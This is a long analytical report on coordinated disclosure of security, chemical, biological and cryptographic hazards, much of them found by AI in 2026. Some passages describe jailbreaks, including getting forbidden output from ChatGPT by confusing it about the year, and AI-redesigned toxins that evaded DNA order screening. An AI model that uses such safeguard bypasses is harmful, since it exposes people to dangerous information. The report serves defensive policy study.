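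Coordination requires someone willing to make the repair. The company that sold a device may have closed, or a volunteer may have abandoned a program that thousands of people still use. When the flaw is in a technical standard, no single maker is responsible for it. Kaminsky's case went well partly because a few groups wrote most of the naming software, and he could get them into one room.

Other makers respond to reports of flaws with legal action. In August 2008, three MIT students planned to describe flaws in Boston's subway tickets at a hacker conference. The transit authority sued, and a federal judge ordered them not to speak. The conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority made public a confidential report on the flaws by including it in a court filing. Another judge lifted the order after ten days.

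The law has become somewhat more favorable to people who find flaws. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a 2016 French law that protects people who act in good faith and report a flaw only to the state's cybersecurity agency, and a European Union rule that will require makers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue them. A finder can also give up the freedom to disclose a flaw by signing a contract, and CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effects of a nondisclosure agreement before they report anything.

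### More flaws than anyone can fix

The volume of flaw reports has become the most serious problem. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs and reports the flaws it finds to the people, often volunteers, who maintain the code.

According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 candidates, many without outside review, to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws.

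In a scathing review of Anthropic's separate public ledger, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Just 15 of those had been marked since early September, while the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that 4,866 more had gone to maintainers and were still waiting.

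Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is too harsh, since most of the findings haven't been checked and maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws known to be fixed, which rose from 6% in May to 12% in November on the dashboard's figures. But the number of reported flaws not known to be fixed also tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450, so maintainers fell further behind even though they were working faster.

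Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used in billions of devices. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he recalled earlier AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist. In February, he ended curl's cash rewards for people who find flaws. The later reports were much better and therefore slower to handle, because deciding whether each real bug was also a security risk took hours or days. By November he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that VulnCheck discusses, he had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor ones, and not yet judged nine.

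A well-staffed software maker can handle more reports. Anthropic says Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked it to send all its reports in bulk without checking each one first. Mozilla received 112 reports and fixed most of the problems in its next major release.

While reports wait, other people find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. It had earlier noted that another company found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. An attacker with a similar model could also find these flaws and tell nobody. There is little sign of this so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, though a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

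Several new coordinators are trying to reduce the load on maintainers. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of two dozen companies that merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By June it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches. This seems the right approach, since maintainers need finished patches more than reports. The Linux Foundation has set up a similar body, Akrites, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

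The US government's version of such a body is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that grew out of the June executive order. It can coordinate repairs but not order them, and when it launched in July, officials hadn't explained how they would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protection matters because a single collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to spies.

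A consultation channel could also borrow a method from Anthropic's ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. An AI engineer could use the same method to prove when she had a result without revealing it, so she would lose less by staying quiet.

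### Reporting flaws in AI models

A flaw in an AI model is often a behaviour rather than a faulty line of code. A certain prompt may bypass the model's safeguards or make it output private information from its training data. Researchers can break a company's terms of use just by testing for such flaws, and many have no obvious place to report what they find.

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and more than 20 colleagues proposed three changes to how AI flaws are reported in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would file a standard report giving the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the harm it could do. AI companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security bugs. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others.

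The proposal also includes a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as stopping once they have shown that the flaw exists and keeping it confidential for a set time. It would also promise not to suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. These promises would help an outsider who tests a released model, but not an engineer who wants to discuss her employer's unreleased one, because the rules cover testing a product and not sharing a trade secret.

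AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly. It also invites researchers who are unsure whether their work fits the rules to ask before they proceed, which gives them a small consultation channel. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry, but only to participants it chose, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Each arrangement covers only one company's products. A shared centre for AI flaws would have to persuade rival companies to trust it with information about their weaknesses.

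CERT/CC already does some of this work. In late 2024 a researcher, David Kuszmar, found that he could get forbidden information from ChatGPT by confusing it about what year it was. The news site BleepingComputer reported that he approached CISA, the FBI and other agencies without getting help, and didn't want to describe something so sensitive to the contractor that handled OpenAI's bug reports. After he had spent weeks failing to reach anyone, CERT/CC gave him the most useful help it could by putting him in touch with OpenAI. It published a note on the flaw in January 2025 and another that April, about two techniques that worked on models from several companies.

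### What the method needs

Coordinated disclosure requires the coordinator to identify someone who can defend against the flaw. Intel could change its chips and Microsoft could change SharePoint, but no company could remove the engineer's training method from everyone else's models.

Delaying disclosure also depends on a fix being possible. Software updates made Spectre harder to exploit but couldn't fully fix chips people already owned. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) similarly allows more time for critical infrastructure. When no repair is coming, waiting helps only if users can protect themselves in another way, such as by switching off the faulty feature.

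Finally, a flaw has to stay secret until people have installed the fix. EternalBlue did most of its damage after Microsoft had issued one. AI is now shortening the time that flaws stay secret. Models find the same flaws independently before a fix is issued, and afterwards they can work out from the fix what it was meant to repair. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was dropping its extra 30 days. It will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them for now, 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027.

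The two policies differ on what to do once a fix is out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give people time to install the fix. Silvanovich thinks such a delay creates a false sense of secrecy, since attackers can learn almost immediately from the fix itself. She is probably right about skilled attackers with good models, but the delay may still slow down others.

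Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users while companies were still improving their repairs. They also feared that staff would fix the flaws Google reported ahead of worse ones, or that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they were bound to miss. For these reasons, Project Zero is phasing the change in. According to CERT/CC's policy, even 45 days is hard for a large organisation, and a shorter limit wouldn't really help. Stenberg's experience suggests that faster checking might save time, and it would help him more than a tighter deadline because he can usually fix a flaw in curl quickly once he has confirmed it.

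## What did AI researchers do when they found chemical and biological hazards?

In 2021 a small drug company found that its AI software could design chemical weapons, and in 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI could disguise toxins from the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders. Both teams worked only on computers, took advice before publishing, and withheld some of their material. Nobody could repair the danger the drug company had found, but the DNA manufacturers could update their software, so Microsoft's team got the weakness fixed before announcing it.

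### A drug company's overnight run

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference on new science that might affect weapons control. The organisers wanted to hear how people could misuse drug-design software, a question the company had never considered. On August 27, 2021, about two weeks before the conference, chief executive Sean Ekins emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to ask for examples. Ekins (2024) reproduces the email in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*.

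The company's model normally steers away from molecules it predicts to be toxic. The company's researchers reversed that goal and left the model running overnight. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical boundary just by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list of molecules, and they never made or tested any of them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right because once they could show that the threat was real, they were obliged not to take it further.

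No biosafety committee had to approve the run, since it involved no organism. According to passages quoted in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), the company's scientists had heard of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals but thought these didn't apply to people who worked on computers.

Ekins presented the result at the conference, a closed online meeting, in mid-September. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms control expert, then joined the project and became co-authors. The company got good advice mainly because people who worked on weapons control had approached it first. A chemist who made the same discovery without an invitation would have had to work out whom to call.

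The team debated whether to publish. Urbina told The Verge that they didn't want to give anyone the idea, but they had found no discussion of it in the scientific literature and thought an adversary might already have had it. *Science* rejected their commentary, so they sent it to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins recalls many months of revisions. He and his colleagues had already limited the details, but the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove many more, even though anyone could obtain the data and software they had used.

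The journal released the commentary too early, in March 2022, before the company was ready. Ekins found out when blogs picked it up. Strangers emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused to share them. It then briefed the White House science office, and in June Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. These officials would have benefited from a warning before newspapers reported the story.

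Some experts doubted that the danger was as great as the headlines suggested. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that weapons programmes have repeatedly failed to do what looked possible in theory. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer drug research, concludes that the run showed how easily someone could redirect such software but did not show that the new molecules were toxic. Urbina accepted that some of the predictions were probably wrong and that making the molecules would be another obstacle. The size of the hazard therefore remained unknown, and measuring it directly would have meant making molecules that might be nerve agents.

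The commentary also proposed a "hotline to authorities" for reporting possible misuse. In 2023 the same four authors published ten recommendations for preventing AI from creating chemical threats, but the hotline was not among them. The closest recommendation was to seek guidance from AI ethics institutes or other experts. A June 2024 report from the US Department of Homeland Security recommended letting people report AI vulnerabilities to the government without fear of prosecution, according to GZERO Media.

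### Microsoft and the DNA companies

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete example to challenge attendees. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, whether freely available AI tools could disguise a toxin so that DNA companies wouldn't recognize it.

Biologists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA for it from a DNA synthesis company. The company checks the customer and uses software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. AI can now rewrite a protein's sequence so that it no longer closely resembles the original, while the protein keeps its shape and perhaps its effect. Horvitz and Wittmann compared this to paraphrasing a sentence. They generated thousands of rewritten versions of the toxin ricin on a computer.

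Horvitz then asked the heads of two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the versions through their screening. Most passed undetected, and according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, all of them did in some tests.

Horvitz said in a Microsoft Research podcast that he then quietly showed the result to a few trusted people, some of them in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the term for a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz also consulted Charlie Bell, the head of Microsoft's security business, and Bell's staff. With their advice, the researchers set up an emergency response team modelled on those that coordinate software repairs. The team had 12 people from eight organisations, including several that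 made screening software.

Jacob Beal, who worked for one of those software makers, asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided they could include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from telling someone, because such a person needs no help with the method. But they may not have had the idea, and the rule doesn't test whether they are discreet.

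Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a first repair within a week or two. The repair might have worked only for ricin, so the team generated tens of thousands of versions of 72 proteins, most of them toxins under export control or similar restrictions. This made the collection more dangerous, but without the added versions nobody could have known whether the repair worked for proteins other than ricin.

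In July 2024, about ten months after the work began, the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and the updated software at the same time. The consortium is an association of DNA makers that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Before the updates, some of the programs had caught hardly any of the versions most likely to still work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), the team's paper in *Science*, reports that the updates greatly improved detection of these versions.

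The repair has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four of the repaired programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the AI tools tested may not yet be able to make a protein that both works and evades the repaired software.

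They expect the present method to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that look unlike anything in nature. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for judging each order by what the protein would do, starting with toxins, but no such system is ready for use. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, would like to see a study like Microsoft's repeated every six months.

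### Eighteen months on what to publish

The team took far longer to decide what to say in public than to make the first repair. Wittmann said they wrote their paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to include. Some experts advised the team that nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others said nobody could build defences without it.

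The team posted a cautious version in December 2024. *Science* rejected the first manuscript it received because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Peer reviewers also asked for some of the details the team had deliberately left out.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, helped find a way out. The team asked whether publishing each item would make harm any easier than it already was with public tools. Much of the missing material passed this test and went back into the paper, which *Science* published on October 2, 2025. IBBIS controls access to the rest, in three tiers:

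- the rewritten protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening caught
- the computer code

Applicants must give a reason for wanting the data and either have a link to a recognisable institution or give a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons and invites a reply. Horvitz arranged an endowment so the reviews can continue indefinitely. *Science* had never accepted such an arrangement before. Wittmann and colleagues used it again in July 2026, when they published the results of the harder test but withheld the supplementary data and referred requests for it to IBBIS.

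Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said in October 2025 that she wanted to help set up ways for AI developers, before they publish a paper, to tell the people who need to respond to it. That would be closer to a consultation channel than the hotline proposed in 2022, which was for reporting misuse. She also invited anyone with a similar problem to talk to her or her colleagues, so developers with worrying biological results already have someone to contact.

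### How well the two teams did without a channel

Neither team had an established channel to turn to, so each had to arrange the four jobs of a channel for itself.

| Job | Collaborations Pharmaceuticals | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the hazard | Weapons specialists saw the result, but nobody could safely test the molecules | DNA companies tested directly whether the designs passed their screening |
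| Advising on a pause | The two scientists stopped on their own judgement | The team kept going, because it needed more examples to test the repair |
| Keeping the secret | The company never released the molecules, but the idea became world news | The team worked discreetly for ten months, and IBBIS now guards the data |
| Reaching people who can act | Most of the official briefings came after publication | DNA makers received the warning and the repair together, 15 months before the *Science* paper |

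Microsoft got a better result largely because of the kind of hazard it found. The weakness was in a few screening programs, which their makers could change. The chemists' hazard came from a general method that worked with public data and software, so there was no single program to fix. Hundreds of companies worldwide make chemicals to order, with little regulation. The chemists suggested waiting lists and other limits on access to drug-design models, but these would work only if many separate developers adopted them, and wouldn't remove software that was already public.

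Like Esvelt and the mirror-life group, Horvitz relied on personal contacts. The chief executive of Twist quickly put him in touch with Diggans. Horvitz already worked with the White House science office and could ask the head of Microsoft's security business for advice.

The AI engineer's training method is closer to the chemists' case. But a person who learned to work with viruses from a model trained this way would still have to obtain biological material. Alexanian notes that a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, which gives DNA companies a chance to intervene. An adviser could warn these companies to expect more capable customers without telling them how the engineer's method works.

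### What AI companies publish from biological tests

AI companies face a similar choice whenever they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives preliminary advice agreed on by the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers.

| Who may see it | What they may usually see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, which models were tested, the main findings and the study's limitations |
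| Trusted networks, such as agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Detailed methods and analysis, full descriptions of how an attack might happen, and techniques used to bring out more of a model's ability |
| Only those who need it to make a decision, such as the model's developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

Information can move between tiers depending on the result. A company would normally name the model it tested, unless that would direct attackers to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. Details of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. If a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous ability, the company might publish only an overall level of risk.

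Some of the experts consulted thought companies should reveal more when they say that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. This is reasonable, but if companies explain reassuring results fully and alarming ones briefly, a short report becomes a clue that the results were alarming, much as the missing fission papers were a clue for Flerov in 1942.

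The experts also disagreed about whether to publish techniques for bringing out more of a model's ability. Many wanted to, but not enough agreed, so the forum put the details in the middle tier. The engineer's training method would probably belong there too. Other AI developers can be part of a trusted network, so she could follow the advice and still hand the method to the companies best able to use it. The forum recommends caution in such cases but doesn't name anyone who could help her decide.

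### Does withholding prevent replication?

Critics of withholding say that other scientists can't check a result if they can't see the data. This matters in the Microsoft case because several authors worked for companies whose screening software the study tested. Withholding can also make a warning less useful. Wittmann and colleagues caution that a program good at catching ordinary threats may be worse at catching AI-designed ones, but they identify the four programs only by number, so a DNA company can't tell from the paper which one to choose.

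Horvitz replied that the team wanted to keep the wrong people from replicating the work, and that tiered access is meant to let everyone else replicate it. Alexanian said that most people with a legitimate purpose should be able to get the data, and that IBBIS designed its rules around reasons to refuse someone rather than reasons to approve them. She also found that people who had committed themselves to responsible protein design were more convinced by this paper than by earlier warnings, because it contained real data.

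The approach is spreading to AI tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) credits to Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, recommends stricter access for riskier tools and says developers must balance security against fair access. This is difficult because a scientist at a famous university can prove her credentials more easily than an independent developer can. IBBIS's exception for people without an institution helps, but its value depends on how generously IBBIS applies it.

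For a result like Microsoft's, tiered access is a good answer to the critics, provided sceptics can get access as easily as colleagues. It would have been less useful to the chemists. Urbina thought a programmer with some knowledge of chemistry could repeat the computer run fairly easily, so the missing details probably didn't prevent much checking or much misuse. The claim that most needed checking was that the new molecules were really toxic, and a scientist would have had to make them to test that.

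## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic twice showed outside experts attacks on new cryptographic systems before publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. They told the US government, which reportedly asked them to pause the research. Both companies are still withholding the details, but rumours spread anyway. The NSA may now require AI companies to show it such discoveries first.

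### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature scheme lets a computer check that a website or message is genuine. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the schemes in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it yet.

On July 28 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the employee supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. An attacker could now break the smallest version of HAWK in about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to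 attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal.

Anthropic consulted academics to confirm its findings and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and some companies. It told HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before the paper's release, and alerted NIST's public mailing list when the paper came out. This was an easy case. No product used HAWK, so a leak would have harmed almost nobody. The people who needed to know were its designers, and anyone who doubted the attack could run it.

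A second result was harder to check. Mythos had found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The model took about a week to devise the attack, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Anthropic predicted that academic cryptographers, like the volunteers who maintain software, would soon receive results faster than they could check them.

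Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that attackers could use immediately, and said that academics, officials and companies would all have to help answer it. The question may already have been practical. VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the leading AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately about encryption since the summer.

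### The lattice results

On November 16, Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers a collection of unpublished results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about lattices seem hard even for quantum computers, and NIST has based several of its new standards on these problems. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the schemes more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit.

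An internal version of Claude had found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it. The attack's running time grows in proportion to n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of each structured piece of the lattice. This quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth. If the multiple were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^100. A method that needed 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^1024.

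The real attack takes far more computation than this simplified formula implies. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by using more pieces, so they don't grow in the way that would most favor the attack.

Anthropic published four papers on November 30. Martin (2026) noted in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of them supported the security of lattice-based systems. Outside cryptographers saw the results two weeks before everyone else.

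### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The cost estimates for the lattice attack come from the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group is new and has 21 members at universities, research institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Phong Nguyen of the French institute Inria. All serve in a personal capacity, so their employers aren't responsible for what the group says.

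The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on disclosing a break, communicating with the people affected, and planning for cryptographic resilience. This makes it one of the few bodies that resemble a consultation channel for AI discoveries, though only for discoveries about cryptography.

Its first assessment was quick and specific. The members judged that the attack came nowhere near breaking the NIST standards but expected someone to improve it soon. They advised organisations to:

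- continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, since an attacker would need far fewer quantum resources to break the older systems
- choose the highest security level that each application can support
- combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that one scheme can be replaced quickly

They also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives. The members had used AI models to refine the attack and estimate its cost, so their review depended partly on the same kind of tool that had found the weakness.

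The group asked AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each. This is a good request because a failed attack by a powerful model is useful evidence that a system is secure, and companies have little reason to publish failures.

Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that the group's website didn't specify how the group chose incidents, how it would publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The site also gives no confidentiality terms, and the only email address it lists is for people who would like to contribute. A cryptographer who had found a serious break could approach a member she already knew, but one who knew no members would have to send a message without knowing who would read it or what confidentiality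 they had promised.

Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on X, which led people to wonder whether the company was behind it. On November 29 he replied that it was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". He added that nobody should read his post as an announcement or a deliberate hint. Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment.

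The concern about the reviewers' independence is reasonable, since an Anthropic employee publicly introduced them a day before they assessed Anthropic's work. But nothing public shows that the company influenced their opinion. They warned that the attack would probably improve, and other cryptographers can check their reasoning against the published papers. Independence would matter far more if the group gave an opinion on a secret result, because outsiders couldn't check its reasoning. The group could help by publishing who invited its members, who paid any costs, and which members have worked for the company whose result they are judging.

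### The weaknesses nobody has published

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These were the discoveries that alarmed governments, and they were unrelated to HAWK or the lattice papers. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics, so programmers can't remove them by correcting code. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public.

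The companies had promptly told the US government, then consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They didn't say which algorithms were weak or whether they had both found the same weaknesses.

Other people have supplied a few clues about how serious the problem is:

- Two people familiar with the disclosures told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects websites, banking and email, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
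- Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the same newspaper that the discovery was new and valid. His agency, which the NSA had briefed, said it concerned algorithms now in use, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.
- Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, also quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk.
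- VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

These accounts can all be true, because a mathematical shortcut may greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical. But the public can't check any of them. Whitehouse's remark is the closest to an outside opinion, but his agency heard about the discovery from the NSA. The review group's assessment covers only the lattice papers.

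### What the NSA asked for

The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. All public information about one comes from journalists citing anonymous sources, and their accounts differ. The Information published the first, *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, on November 30. The *New York Times* followed on December 3, and Axios and Reuters on December 6. The Reuters story is also available from Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

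| Report | What it adds about the pause |
|---|---|
| The Information | OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography |
| *New York Times*, as summarised by Faisal | Some weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and to leave further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency |
| Axios, by VandeHei | The administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did |
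| Reuters | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November |

Faisal dates Chen's order to mid-November. The reports fit together most simply if Anthropic stopped first, in October, and the other two companies followed a few weeks later. But the October date comes from only one of the two people who spoke to Reuters. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, repeats the October date but also says the order came in the week of the public warning, and the two are hard to reconcile.

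Chen reportedly warned his staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Chen wanted such work kept "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment on the report.

On December 2 the NSA publicly told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the NSA's explanation that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the call. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than the AI companies had expected, and that all three welcomed the guidance that followed.

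Four days later, Reuters described rules the NSA had proposed to the companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. The agency would get a first look at any significant discovery in AI code-breaking, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

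If they became requirements, they would go well beyond the voluntary review that cryptographers agreed to in 1981. Reuters said the clearance rule could be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. The government usually requires clearances for people who do sensitive work for it, and has rarely required them for theoretical science.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed content with this. He told a podcast that encryption was a special case, and that who sees what and when was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make". The companies say they approached the government early and discussed what to disclose. If Altman is right, whoever finds a weakness no longer makes the final decision about disclosure, and a process that began partly as consultation has become closer to a system of permission.

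The NSA also has power over the companies' products. According to VandeHei, it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that reports a dangerous discovery therefore gives evidence about its model to an agency that could delay the model's release.

### How well the secret held

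The technical details have stayed secret so far, but the public learned that they were being withheld. The companies' talks with the government stayed private for months, even though at least three companies and two government bodies knew about them.

By October, outsiders already suspected that AI might threaten encryption. After OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, an expert at Johns Hopkins University warned that "We might lose public key cryptography", as Roberts (2026) reported in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*. He could infer this without a leak, because anyone could see that the models were solving hard problems and that encryption depends on hard problems.

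According to Martin, more specific rumours built up during the two weeks before November 30. Anthropic had sent out its lattice results on November 16, and Chen gave his order at about the same time. Either event could have started the rumours, though there is no public proof of a leak. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. He isn't on the review group's list of members, so knowledge of the result had apparently spread beyond the group. His post didn't reveal a method, but it drew attention to the subject and confirmed that the rumours had some basis.

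Many of the rumours were wrong. People claimed on social media that someone had broken RSA, or had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) mentions another rumour, that models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. On November 28, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried to calm its customers by saying that it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat.

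The review group may have unintentionally added to the speculation. It appeared that same weekend, an Anthropic employee drew attention to it, and its web page listed a "forthcoming" statement. People reasonably inferred that a group set up to review cryptographic incidents had an incident to review. If the group had already existed for a year and published a few routine opinions, its activity would have revealed much less.

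On Monday, November 30, Anthropic publicly described a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. On Wednesday the NSA told people to adopt those standards quickly because of a different discovery, while the NSA and two other government bodies denied in a joint statement that there was any "immediate and widespread threat". These statements were consistent, but a reader who didn't know the two discoveries were separate could easily have thought somebody was lying. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how bad the threat was.

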